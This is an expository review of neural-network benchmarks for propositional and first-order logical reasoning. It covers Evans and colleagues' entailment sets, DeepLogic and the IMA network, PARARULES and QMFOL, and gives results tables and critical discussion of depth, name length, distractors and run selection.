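Evans and colleagues split a single large collection into the training, validation and easy problems, so accuracy on the easy set is in-distribution accuracy, or very nearly so. Easy problems are on average a little larger than training problems, although the settings are identical. This is probably because short formulas have the most renamed copies, so the filter for such copies removes them from the test sets more often.

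The settings are also an imperfect guide to what the problems contain. For the massive set, the generator could choose from at least twenty letters, but the average problem contains 18.4 because a formula need not use every available letter.

For the massive set, Evans and colleagues dropped the groups of four. They drew a pair in which A entails B, altered B at random until A no longer entailed it, and used the altered B for the false problem. They made the false problems of the exam set the same way. Its true problems are classic entailments from logic textbooks, so it is the only set whose problems did not start from a generator. The textbook problems are also much smaller than the others.

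They compared eleven models. Two are baselines that should do badly. They represent each formula by the average of its symbols and ignore the order, which is why such a model is called a bag of words. In the linear version, each formula contributes separately to a total score, exactly as in the argument above, while the MLP version passes the two averages through a small network that can combine them. Most of the other models fall into these types:

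- An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads symbols one at a time and keeps a running memory. The encoders summarise A and B separately, while the traversal models read both in a single pass. The bidirectional versions read in both directions.
- A convolutional network looks for patterns among neighbouring symbols.
- A Transformer, the design on which current language models are based, lets every position in the input draw on every other.
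- TreeNet and TreeLSTM receive the grammatical structure of each formula and build up its representation from the letters, operator by operator.

The eleventh model, PossibleWorldNet, is Evans and colleagues' own. Let sat(w, A) be 1 if A is true in situation w, and 0 if it is false. Then

A entails B exactly when sat(w, A) ≤ sat(w, B) for every w.

A single situation in which A is true and B is false violates the inequality, which shows that A does not entail B. PossibleWorldNet keeps this structure but replaces each situation with a list of random numbers. It evaluates both formulas on each list, following the formulas' tree structure, and learns how to compare the two results. It then multiplies the comparisons from all the lists, so a single clear failure brings the answer close to zero.

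Evans and colleagues tried many configurations of each model, trained each configuration three times and kept the one with the best validation score. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and chance is 50.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Big | Massive | Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bag of words | 51.4 | 50.0 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP bag of words | 57.1 | 51.0 | 55.8 | 49.9 | 56.0 |
| Transformer | 56.8 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 46.9 |
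| Convolutional encoder | 59.7 | 52.6 | 54.9 | 50.4 | 54.0 |
| LSTM encoder | 68.3 | 58.1 | 61.1 | 52.7 | 70.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM encoder | 65.8 | 58.2 | 61.5 | 51.6 | 78.0 |
| LSTM traversal | 61.8 | 56.2 | 57.3 | 50.6 | 61.0 |
| Bidirectional LSTM traversal | 64.0 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 50.5 | 66.0 |
| TreeNet | 72.2 | 69.7 | 67.9 | 56.6 | 85.0 |
| TreeLSTM | 77.8 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 59.3 | 75.0 |
| PossibleWorldNet | 98.6 | 96.7 | 93.9 | 73.4 | 96.0 |

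The running text of the paper gives slightly higher figures for PossibleWorldNet, 99.3 on easy and 97.3 on hard.

The linear baseline stays close to chance everywhere, as expected from the groups of four. The MLP version scores 57.1 on the easy set, so some clue remains after the balancing. Evans and colleagues do not identify it, but shared letters are a good candidate. If A and B have no letters in common, A cannot entail B unless A can never be true or B can never be false, and a model that ignores word order can still detect this. The clue should be weak in the hard set, where long formulas drawn from a few letters will share most of them, and the MLP scores 51.0 there. It should disappear from the massive set, where the altered B probably keeps most of its letters, and the MLP scores 49.9.

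The Transformer did no better on the easy test set than this baseline, which cannot tell `p and not q` from `q and not p`. That Transformer was trained on 100,000 short formulas in 2018, and its score is weak evidence about today's much larger Transformers.

The three models that receive the tree structure did best on the easy, hard, big and massive test sets. Evans and colleagues conclude that building in a formula's structure helps when that structure is unambiguous, as in logic or programming languages. PossibleWorldNet also has the definition of entailment built into its design, so its score of 98.6 doesn't show how much a network can learn with no logic supplied, which is what Cingillioglu and Russo wanted to find out with DeepLogic.

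The choice of letters in a problem also affected scores, although it makes no difference to the logic. Evans and colleagues trained each model with and without randomly swapping the letters within a problem. Swapping added 2 or 3 points for some of the weaker models and 7 to 15 for the tree-based ones.

The scores also don't follow the order of the grades. Seven of the eleven models did better on big than on hard. The big set has more letters and operators on average, but its ranges are wider, so it also includes problems with one to four letters, which the hard set excludes. TreeNet scored 85.0 on the exam set and 72.2 on easy. The exam problems are out of distribution because they come from textbooks, but the average one has only about six truth-table rows, so a shift in distribution can make a test easier. The exam set has only 100 problems, which gives a score of 85 a standard error of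 about 3.6 points, so the ten-point gap between TreeNet and TreeLSTM may be due to chance.

PossibleWorldNet loses most of its lead between the big and massive sets, where its accuracy falls from 93.9 to 73.4 per cent. The massive set has larger problems and also constructs its false problems differently, so the fall cannot be divided between the two changes, much as the effects of name length and distractors cannot be separated in DeepLogic. Size could explain the fall because the model considers at most 256 worlds, while the average massive problem has over 800,000 truth-table rows. On the hard set, Evans and colleagues estimated the chance that a random sample of truth-table rows would include one that refutes the entailment. It was 75.9 per cent with 32 rows and 97.2 per cent with 256, close to PossibleWorldNet's 96.7. In the massive set's false problems, however, an altered copy of B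 may agree with the original in nearly every situation. Very few rows would then refute the entailment, and a sampler would probably miss them.

TreeLSTM, the best of the other models, scored 59.3% on the massive set, equivalent to solving only about 19 problems in a hundred after correcting for guessing.

### What a grade refers to

*LogicInference* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2022), a dataset of inference problems in propositional logic and a small part of first-order logic, has three splits between training and test data. One split is random and gives in-distribution accuracy. In another, the test problems need chains of reasoning that do not occur in training, and in the third they need longer chains than those in training.

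These terms make it easier to see what a benchmark leaves out. DeepLogic's easy, medium and hard sets contain no new or longer chains, since every template and number of steps also occurs in training. They differ from the training data only in the names and the amount of irrelevant text. In the hard set of Evans and colleagues, by contrast, the formulas are longer than any in training but use the same twenty-six letters.

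The same grade names can mean different things even within one work. Cingillioglu uses easy, medium and hard again in his thesis for a task about graphs, which are networks of points joined by labelled links. The learner sees graphs marked yes or no and must find the hidden patterns that decide the answer. The grades set the size of these patterns, which average 7.3 links at easy, 37.3 at medium and 50.6 at hard. Each grade has 2,000 training graphs and 1,000 test graphs with the same settings, so even the hard test is in distribution. Symbolic rule learners, which search for rules by logical methods, run out of time at the medium grade, whereas Prolog answers every DeepLogic query at every grade. More recently, *SLR* (2025), a framework for testing whether language models can find the rule behind a set of examples, puts a "basic" tier below its easy one.

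TreeLSTM's 77.8 per cent on the easy set of Evans and colleagues is not directly comparable with the 0.91 that the best DeepLogic network averaged on its easy set. The first set tested TreeLSTM on new formulas of a familiar size, while the second tested the DeepLogic network on familiar inferences with unfamiliar names. Neither score indicates how that network would do on the other test.

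## How did networks trained on short programs do on the harder test sets?

The Iterative Memory Attention network, or IMA, had the highest average accuracy on DeepLogic's easy set, at 0.91. Cingillioglu and Russo designed it to follow the steps of backward chaining. Its average fell to 0.86 on the medium set and 0.83 on the hard set. The three other networks they trained scored between 0.51 and 0.66 on the hard set, where guessing would give 0.50.

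### How the IMA network works

Prolog holds a current goal, finds a line whose head matches it, and replaces the goal with the body of that line. IMA has a counterpart for each of these parts, but it works with vectors, which are lists of numbers (64 numbers each in the main experiments). The vector that represents the current goal is called the state.

Ordinary code first splits the program into lines and each line into literals, which are atoms with or without `not` in front. The network therefore doesn't have to learn what the full stops, the commas between atoms and the sign `:-` separate, but it still has to learn how to read everything inside a literal.

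The two-step program built by hand earlier has the lines `kd(X, Y) :- m(Y, X).`, `m(A, B) :- tz(A, B).` and `tz(ru, e).`, and the query `kd(e, ru)`.

The first part of IMA turns each literal into a vector, its embedding. It uses a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM that keeps a single running vector. For literal j of line i, where j = 0 is the head,

cᵢⱼ = GRU(characters of the literal, read backwards).

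Reading backwards puts the predicate last, where it has the most influence on the result. The same GRU embeds the query as a vector q, which is the initial state s⁰.

The second part is attention, which gives every line a weight. With sᵗ for the state at iteration t and rᵢ for the embedding of the head of line i, the network computes

xᵢ = [sᵗ ; q ; rᵢ ; (sᵗ − rᵢ)² ; sᵗ ⊙ rᵢ]

αᵢ = σ(W tanh(U xᵢ + b) + b′).

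The semicolons join five vectors end to end, and the square and the product ⊙ work number by number. Where the state and the head agree, (sᵗ − rᵢ)² is close to zero, which makes a match easy for the network to detect. Training sets the values of W, U, b and b′. The sigmoid function σ maps its input to between 0 and 1. In the first iteration on the example, the ideal weight would be near 1 for the `kd` line and near 0 for each of the others.

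The third part applies the lines. Another GRU, which Cingillioglu and Russo call the unifier, reads the literals of a line from the head onwards, starting from the current state:

uᵢ = GRU(cᵢ₀, cᵢ₁, …), starting from sᵗ.

If the state represents `kd(e, ru)` and the line is `kd(X, Y) :- m(Y, X).`, the output should represent `m(ru, e)`. The unifier would have to match X with `e` and Y with `ru`, then swap their order. The design has no built-in step for this substitution, so the network has to learn it in training.

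The unifier processes every line, relevant or not, and the weights settle how much each result counts towards the new state:

sᵗ⁺¹ = Σᵢ αᵢ uᵢ.

The network then repeats the last three steps with the new state. In the example, the state should pass from `kd(e, ru)` to `m(ru, e)` to `tz(ru, e)`, and a third iteration should match the fact. A chain of n rules therefore needs n + 1 iterations. IMA runs four for every program, which is just enough for the three-step task. To fill spare iterations, Cingillioglu and Russo add a line of zeros that lets the network keep its state unchanged. They also add a blank rule with a trainable embedding, which the network often attends to when no line fits. After the last iteration, the network computes its answer, a number between 0 and 1, as σ(w · s⁴ + b″).

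Only the final answer has a label, so training could produce quite different behaviour from this. Cingillioglu plotted a trained network's attention weights on a few small programs. On a three-step program, the weights moved down the chain to the final fact, roughly as in backward chaining. On AND and OR programs, they spread over several lines at once. Prolog tries one matching rule and returns to the others if it fails. IMA has a single state and cannot go back, so it follows several branches together. It can therefore finish in fewer iterations than Prolog, but Cingillioglu expects the method to deteriorate when many rules match. One version of IMA learned to work forwards from the facts instead when the unifier read each line from right to left and the training data left out the unification task. It needed more training, and the results do not include its scores.

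Cingillioglu and Russo tried three versions of IMA. The first uses the sigmoid weights above. The second uses softmax, which rescales the weights to add up to 1 across the lines. The third also uses softmax, but compares the state with an embedding of the whole line rather than just its head.

The networks they compared it with differ as follows:

- The LSTM reads the query and then the whole program in a single pass, character by character, and answers from its final memory.
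- The Dynamic Memory Network (DMN) embeds each line as a whole and updates its state with a GRU that passes over the lines, where IMA takes a weighted sum.
- The Memory Attention Control network (MAC), developed for answering questions about images, also embeds whole lines and keeps separate vectors for what it is currently asking and what it has found so far.

The comparison reflects differences in input format as well as architecture. IMA receives the program split into literals, DMN and MAC receive it split into lines, and the LSTM has to find every boundary itself.

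### Training and scores

Each network trained for 120 passes over 20,000 programs (40,000 labelled queries) per task, and one set of weights handled all twelve tasks. In multi-task training, the network saw every task from the start and always ran four iterations. In curriculum training, it began with facts and unification and ran one iteration. It added one-step deduction, OR and their negated versions with the second iteration. Two-step deduction, transitivity and the two AND tasks came with the third, and the three-step task and the negated two-step task came with the fourth.

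Cingillioglu and Russo trained each network three times and report the best run. The table gives accuracy on the easy set for eleven of the tasks, and the averages for all three harder sets are at the bottom. The averages also include transitivity, on which every network scored between 0.50 and 0.52. The last column comes from curriculum training and the others from multi-task training.

| Task | LSTM | MAC | DMN | IMA, sigmoid | IMA, softmax | IMA, whole lines | IMA, sigmoid, curriculum |
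|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Unification | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| One step | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Two steps | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Three steps | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| AND | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
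| OR | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| One step, negated | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Two steps, negated | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| AND, one atom negated | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| OR, one rule negated | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Easy average | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
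| Medium average | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Hard average | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

After correction for guessing, the best IMA network solved about 82 per cent of the easy problems and 66 per cent of the hard ones. DMN solved 58 per cent of the easy problems and 32 per cent of the hard ones, and MAC solved 62 and 26 per cent. The LSTM solved 14 per cent of the easy problems and almost none of the hard ones.

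The sigmoid and softmax versions of IMA score the same on the easy set, but the sigmoid version is eight points ahead on the hard one. A possible reason, judging from the formulas, is that softmax weights share a fixed total, so every added line takes some weight from the line that matters. A sigmoid weight depends only on its own line, the state and the query, so added lines don't change it, although each still contributes a little to the sum. DMN, which also uses sigmoid weights, starts behind MAC, which uses softmax, but ends ahead of it. Cingillioglu and Russo did not test this explanation. They attribute the general fall in accuracy to the fixed size of the state vector, which has to hold longer and longer names, and they ran separate experiments on name length and proof depth.

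### What the averages hide

Transitivity lowers every average. Without it, the best IMA network's average on the easy test set rises from 0.91 to 0.95. The network is very good at most tasks and useless at transitivity, but the 0.91 alone could suggest that it is fairly good at all of them.

Cingillioglu and Russo give only the averages across tasks for the medium and hard sets. An average of 0.83 on the hard set could come from 0.86 on eleven tasks and 0.50 on transitivity, or from perfect scores on eight tasks and chance on the other four, which would be a quite different finding.

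With 10,000 test programs per task, the standard error from sampling is at most half a percentage point for one task and about 0.15 of a point for the average of twelve. Scores probably vary much more between training runs, and a table of best runs does not show this variation. If the scores of repeated runs follow a normal distribution, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of three points, picking the best run adds about two and a half points to a score, and the gain is larger for networks whose scores vary more. Evans and colleagues picked their best runs by validation score, but Cingillioglu and Russo do not state which set they used to pick theirs.

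IMA also had the advantage of a search over vector sizes. Cingillioglu and Russo trained it with five sizes from 32 to 128, with three curriculum runs each, and reported results for size 64, which produced the highest single score. They used size 64 for the other networks without a similar search.

Some of the task scores also look erratic. DMN scored 0.67 on the two-step task but 0.85 on its negated version, which has the same chain with the answer reversed, and it did better on three steps than on one. A network that had learned to follow chains should not show this pattern, but one run is not enough to tell whether the cause is the network or chance variation in training.

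The ranking of the architectures is better supported. Across both ways of training, the worst of the six IMA results beats the best of the four DMN and MAC results on each of the easy, medium and hard sets. Luck in picking runs is unlikely to explain that. The results give much weaker support for smaller differences, such as the one point between the sigmoid and softmax versions on the easy set.

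The results table also omits validation accuracy, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the networks lost between the validation set and the easy set. Validation accuracy appears only in a plot comparing the two ways of training, averaged over the vector sizes and runs of the softmax version. In the earlier version of the paper, the best network averaged 0.97 on problems with the training settings, which gives a rough idea of validation accuracy, though that network and its training may have differed.

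### Transitivity

In a transitivity problem, the false query fails only because the rule's two conditions must hold for the same value of the variable they share. A network that checked each condition separately would answer yes to both queries of a pair and score 0.50.

Cingillioglu and Russo suspect that the length of the names caused the trouble. During training, the networks had bound this kind of variable only to constants of one or two letters, and may have failed to extend the skill to longer ones. They do not report a transitivity score on the validation set, which would test the idea, but the earlier average of 0.97 offers indirect support. If it covered the same twelve tasks, transitivity must have been above chance, because eleven perfect scores and one of 0.50 average only 0.958. Some network would then have done better than chance on transitivity with short names and lost that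 ability with names of up to four letters.

### Why the curriculum did not help

Every network had a lower average with the curriculum on all three harder sets, although Cingillioglu and Russo had expected gradual training to generalise better because the tasks build on one another. On the easy set, MAC fell from 0.81 to 0.69, DMN from 0.79 to 0.68, and the best IMA version from 0.91 to 0.87. On the hard set, the best IMA version fell from 0.83 to 0.76.

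They attribute this to the lack of any reward for learning reusable skills. A network that has to solve only the current tasks learns whatever works for them, and learning to solve OR in two iterations doesn't help it solve AND in three. The networks' failure to extend one-step deduction to two steps is consistent with this explanation.

The sigmoid version of IMA lost 15 points on one AND task and 21 on the other, which together account for four fifths of its loss on the easy set. Its scores on the chain tasks barely changed, even on the two added to training last, so adding tasks late and training on them for less time does not by itself explain the losses. Unlike the chain tasks, the AND tasks have two goals to prove, and both must fit into one state vector. A network that spent its early training on single goals may have settled on a state with no room for a second. The losses for DMN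 and MAC were spread across more tasks, including the chains.

### The same generator with one-letter names

Cingillioglu and Russo (2019), in *Learning Invariants through Soft Unification*, reused the generator to test another design, the Unification Memory Network. It takes one training problem as a template and learns, for each symbol s in it, a number ψ(s) between 0 and 1 that measures how far the symbol should act as a variable. Given a new problem, it uses attention to find the counterpart of each template symbol and then computes a blend:

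new symbol = ψ(s) × counterpart + (1 − ψ(s)) × original symbol.

A memory network answers the query from the filled-in template. Ordinary unification either succeeds or fails, whereas this soft version always produces some mixture.

In these experiments, every predicate and constant had a one-letter name. The networks trained on 1,000 programs (2,000 queries) per task and were tested on another 1,000 programs with the same settings, so the results are all in distribution. Some networks received hints during training about which lines to use at each step. The table gives the average error over the twelve tasks, in per cent, where guessing would give 50.

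| Network | Without hints | With hints |
|---|---|---|
| Unification Memory Network, one template | 37.7 | 27.4 |
| IMA, retrained on the same data | 38.8 | 31.5 |

IMA did far worse here, on familiar one-letter names, than on DeepLogic's hard set, where its error was 17 per cent. The obvious difference is that it had a twentieth as many training queries here. Without hints, it learned facts and nearly learned unification, with errors of 2.8 and 9.7 per cent, but was at or near chance on most of the other tasks.

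Long names cannot explain IMA's failure on transitivity, because the test names were no longer than the training names. Its error was 48.6 per cent without hints and 49.3 per cent with them. A shortage of training data could be the reason. The Unification Memory Network, trained on 20,000 queries with hints, reduced its transitivity error to 5.0 per cent. Without hints, and with three templates instead of one, its error was 39.6 per cent. The generator's transitivity problems are therefore learnable, but a network may need to know which facts belong together before it can find the shared constant. DeepLogic's scores are not enough to tell whether this or name length explains its failure.

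For comparison, Cingillioglu and Russo also list errors for DMN and IMA trained on 40,000 queries, averaging 21.2 and 9.1 per cent, which they say come from a different instance of the dataset made with the same script. All 24 task errors match DeepLogic's easy-set accuracies exactly. For example, DMN's accuracy of 0.87 on unification becomes an error of 13.0, and IMA's 0.86 on the negated OR task becomes 14.0. These networks were therefore tested on the easy set, whose problems have longer names and more distractors than their training data. The Unification Memory Network was tested on problems with the same settings as its training data, and its best results also used hints. Its average error of 12.2 per cent with 20,000 queries is therefore in-distribution, while IMA's 9.1 is out-of-distribution. This makes the table misleading in the newer network's favour, even though the same script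 generated both datasets.

The generator's settings also affect error within distribution. With 20,000 queries and hints, the Unification Memory Network's error was 2.4 per cent when all atoms had one argument and 12.2 per cent when they had one or two. One-argument atoms all have the same shape, so matching symbols by position is always right. The one-argument version omits the transitivity task, which needs two arguments, but this does not explain the gap, since the other eleven tasks still average nearly 13 per cent error in the mixed version.

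Two of the paper's tables show some of the variation that reporting the best of three runs hides. They appear to contain the same configuration, with 2,000 queries, hints and three templates, trained on separate occasions. The error on the negated two-step task is 48.0 per cent in one table and 39.6 in the other, even though both figures are the best of three runs. Sampling error on 2,000 test queries is only about one point, so most of the difference must come from training. The 1.1-point difference between the two networks in the column without hints could easily be noise.

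### From letters to English sentences

Bao, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Step Deductive Reasoning Over Natural Language*, adapted IMA to rules written in English. A typical problem states that Anne is rough, that rough people are young and that all young people are cold, and asks whether Anne is cold. Their network, IMA-GloVe-GA, reads words instead of characters and starts from GloVe, a published set of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. It also replaces IMA's weighted sum with gated attention. The network goes through the lines in turn, and the weight gᵢ of each line controls how much of the running vector it overwrites:

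hᵢ = gᵢ ⊙ h̃ᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) ⊙ hᵢ₋₁,

where h̃ᵢ is the new content that line i proposes. IMA's sum is the same whatever the order of the lines, but this update is not, because a later line can overwrite an earlier one.

The main test was PARARULES, an English dataset of problems that need up to five rules, made with AllenAI's ruletaker generator. All the networks trained on problems of every depth, along with some sentences that people had paraphrased. For comparison, Bao and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large, a Transformer already trained on a large body of ordinary text.

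| Network | Up to 3 rules | Up to 5 rules | Up to 5 rules, with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| MAC | 0.763 | 0.701 | 0.652 |
| DMN | 0.827 | 0.779 | 0.666 |
| IMA, sigmoid | 0.842 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| IMA-GloVe-GA | 0.927 | 0.879 | 0.741 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.979 | 0.967 | 0.949 |

The recurrent networks ranked much as they did in DeepLogic, and gated attention raised IMA's average accuracy over the seven test sets by 7.8 points. RoBERTa-Large beat all the recurrent networks, and its lead was largest on the paraphrases, where pretraining on ordinary English should help most.

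Bao and colleagues then looked for out-of-distribution problems on which the smaller network might do better. They used ConceptRules V1, an English dataset in two versions. The simplified version has 385 entities and 7 relations and lists its rules in a regular order. The full version has 4,048 entities and 24 relations, and its rules are shuffled.

| Network | Trained on simplified, tested on simplified | Trained on simplified, tested on full | Trained on full, tested on full | Trained on full, tested on simplified |
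|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMA, sigmoid | 0.994 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.844 |
| IMA-GloVe-GA | 0.998 | 0.747 | 0.999 | 0.851 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.997 | 0.503 | 0.995 | 0.927 |

All three networks were almost perfect in distribution. After training on the simplified version, RoBERTa-Large dropped to chance on the full one, and Bao and colleagues conclude that it had relied on the order of the rules. They may be right, but the full version also has ten times as many entities and three times as many relations, so the unfamiliar content could have caused the drop. Differences in training could also have contributed. For PARARULES, Bao and colleagues reshuffled the rules in every batch for the recurrent networks but fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large with a separate published script. If they did the same here, the recurrent networks trained on shuffled rules and RoBERTa-Large may not have. In the other direction,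 from full to simplified, RoBERTa-Large generalised best, by almost eight points. The experiment does not establish that either design generalises better overall.

The results on depth are also hard to interpret. On ConceptRules V2, a later version that labels each problem with its depth, IMA trained only on one-step problems scored 0.997 on three-step problems. In DeepLogic, IMA's accuracy fell steadily once chains grew longer than those in training. Many of the three-step problems in ConceptRules V2 probably did not require three steps, since it seems unlikely that English wording made deeper reasoning much easier.

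Bao and colleagues also noticed that their datasets contain few deep problems. PARARULES has 290,435 training examples that need no rule and 7,325 that need five. To balance this, they generated PARARULE-Plus, with about 90,000 training problems at each depth from two to five, and added it to RoBERTa-Large's training. When the original training stopped at depth two, the addition raised accuracy from 0.562 to 0.771 at depth three, from 0.481 to 0.675 at depth four and from 0.452 to 0.661 at depth five. The gains show that training on deep problems helps, but because the model had now seen these depths, they do not show that it could extend shallow reasoning by itself.

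Adding PARARULE-Plus to the training data, however, raised only 11 of the 28 scores across four training mixtures and seven test sets, and lowered the other 17. When the original training data already went up to depth five, the addition cut accuracy at depth three from 0.907 to 0.826. Several of the gains are tiny, such as 0.001 at depth five, where the test set has 2,086 problems and the sampling error is about 0.005. Bao and colleagues report a single random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown here too. They also did not train IMA-GloVe-GA on the new data, so they show a benefit only for RoBERTa-Large.

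Accuracy depended on the generator as well as the depth of the problems. RoBERTa-Large answered 77 per cent of the three-step problems in PARARULES correctly after training on 90,000 three-step problems from PARARULE-Plus. It answered 90 per cent correctly after training on at most 48,000 three-step problems from PARARULES itself.

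## What causes the fall: longer symbols, more distractors or deeper proofs?

DeepLogic's harder test sets lengthen the names and add distractors at the same time, so either change could explain why IMA's average falls from 0.91 on the easy set to 0.83 on the hard one. Proof depth can't explain it, because every set uses the same templates. Cingillioglu and Russo also tested much longer names and much deeper chains in separate experiments, but they did not test distractors alone. The best evidence on distractors comes from later tests of language models.

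### Longer names

The experiment on names tested networks trained on names of one or two letters on one-step deduction with random predicates and constants of up to 64 letters. The networks handled the longer names, and IMA did best. Cingillioglu reports that IMA's accuracy stayed above 0.9 throughout, although 64 letters is more than five times the length of the longest name in the hard set.

This is a little surprising, because IMA's embeddings do saturate as names get longer. Cingillioglu and Russo embedded a predicate made of the letter `p` repeated up to 64 times and plotted the vectors in two dimensions. As the name grew, the points converged on two places, one for odd lengths and one for even. The training data may explain the split, since names there had one or two letters and a signal for odd or even was enough to tell `p` from `pp`. Cingillioglu expects the network could still tell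 63 letters from 64. But the points for 62 and 64 letters almost coincide, so it would probably confuse those, unless they differ in a dimension the plot leaves out.

Random names rarely expose this weakness. Two random names share their first three letters only once in 26³ = 17,576 cases, so a network that keeps a rough record of a few letters will almost never confuse them. Because IMA reads backwards, the first letters of the predicate count most. Cingillioglu and Russo compare this to checking the last few digits of two phone numbers. Names that differ in one letter in the middle would be a much harder test, but a random generator practically never produces such a pair at 64 letters. The experiment shows that IMA tolerates long names, but not that it compares them letter by letter, as unification requires.

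Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Cingillioglu and Russo's explanation that accuracy falls across the test sets because longer names overfill the state vector. If that were the main cause, one-step accuracy should have dropped long before 64 letters. Accuracy also fell from easy to hard in much the same way at every vector size from 32 to 128, so quadrupling the vector size did not help.

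A rough calculation also suggests that a vector of 64 numbers has room for an atom made of three 12-letter names. A random letter carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, so the atom carries about 170 bits, while the vector can hold 2,048 at the usual 32 bits per number. Cingillioglu and Russo accept that such a vector can in theory hold a great deal, but doubt that training finds an efficient way to use it.

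Distractors are the obvious remaining candidate, but this is an inference from one task, one-step deduction, which has a single goal. The AND tasks and transitivity have two goals, so long names might still overload the state there. Cingillioglu and Russo give no hard-set score for one-step deduction alone. If that score were well below IMA's accuracy on 12-letter names in the separate experiment, distractors would be the cause, at least for that task.

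### More distractors

One way in which distractors could do damage follows from the arithmetic of attention. In the softmax version of IMA, each line i gets a score zᵢ and then the weight

αᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose that the right rule scores 4 points more than every other line. With n lines in the program, its weight is

α = e⁴ / (e⁴ + n − 1), where e⁴ ≈ 54.6.

In a program of 6 lines, about the size of DeepLogic's training samples, the right rule gets 0.92 of the weight. The hard set adds ten distractors, which makes 16 lines and cuts the weight to 0.78. With 30 lines it is 0.65, so the other lines supply about a third of the new state, even though the network matches the right rule exactly as well as before.

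IMA repeats this step four times. If nothing corrected the state between steps, the share of it that came from the right rules would be 0.92⁴ ≈ 0.70 with 6 lines, 0.38 with 16 and 0.18 with 30. This is a worst case, since the unifier can learn to correct a slightly blurred state.

A modestly larger lead would fix this. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of lines, so the right rule needs a lead of about 5.8, instead of 4, to get back to a weight of 0.92 among 30 lines. But DeepLogic's training programs all have two distractors, so training did little to push the lead beyond what those programs needed.

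Irrelevant lines can also affect the sigmoid version, even though its weights don't have to sum to a fixed total. A score of −4 gives an irrelevant line a sigmoid weight of 0.018, and 29 such lines add up to 0.52, compared with 0.98 for a correct rule with a score of 4. Nobody has published the margins that IMA learned, so these figures show only how large the effect could be.

DeepLogic's distractors share no predicates with the relevant lines. *QMFOL* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses distractors that are harder to dismiss. Its generator works in monadic first-order logic, where every predicate has one argument. It starts with a chain of rules of a chosen depth, then widens the rules with extra conditions ("and") or extra possible conclusions ("or"). For a distractor, it either copies one of these rules and swaps one predicate for a new one, or writes a new rule about an existing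 predicate. In the archive example, a distractor of the copied kind might be "anyone who has lost a key is suspended", which has the right conclusion but can't be used because nobody is said to have lost a key.

A language model then translates each problem into English, using a topic such as food or university life. To catch translation errors, Zheng and colleagues have the model translate the English back into logic. They then run a theorem prover on the result and discard the text if the label has changed. The benchmark has 2,880 problems, 576 for each of five distractor counts. The answers true, false and unknown are equally common, so guessing would score 33 per cent. The table gives the accuracy of eight model configurations, in per cent.

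| Model | 0 distractors | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | Fall from 0 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 98.1 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 96.9 | 96.4 | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning on | 92.4 | 92.2 | 91.0 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2 | 94.1 | 92.2 | 89.6 | 87.8 | 9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9 | 82.1 | 79.0 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 9.4 |
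| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1 | 63.0 | 60.9 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning off | 87.7 | 82.6 | 73.1 | 71.5 | 66.1 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.7 | 69.6 | 62.0 | 58.7 | 50.3 | 26.4 |

Gemini's fall is a difference of five problems out of 576 and may be noise. Comparing DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning (a long written working-out before the answer) is more informative. Reasoning adds less than five points to its score when there are no distractors and almost 24 when there are twenty. Writing out the steps may let a model pick the relevant rules one at a time instead of weighing them all at once. Reasoning doesn't always help enough, since Qwen3-32B also reasons before it answers and lost more than any other model.

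Twenty extra rules also make the text longer, and length alone might have lowered accuracy. Problems with twenty distractors were on average 603 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than those with none. To test the effect of length on Qwen3-32B, Zheng and colleagues added 600 tokens of filler, labelled as unimportant, to the problems without distractors. Accuracy was 76.7 per cent with neither filler nor distractors, 75.7 with the filler and 50.3 with the distractors. Length therefore accounts for about one point of the 26-point drop.

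They ran this check on only one model, the one that distractors hurt most. Filler is also easier to ignore than an irrelevant rule, because a model has to process a rule to determine that it's irrelevant. A third version of the problems, with twenty rules about unrelated predicates, would show whether the fall in accuracy comes from the number of rules or from their resemblance to the relevant ones. DeepLogic's distractors are unrelated in this way.

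### Deeper proofs

DeepLogic's training chains have at most three steps. To test depth, Cingillioglu and Russo generated chains of up to 32 steps and gave each network enough iterations to finish them. Every network's accuracy fell steadily beyond three steps. The researchers suspect that each iteration loses a little of the information in the state. Cingillioglu describes this loss as noise that accumulates with each step.

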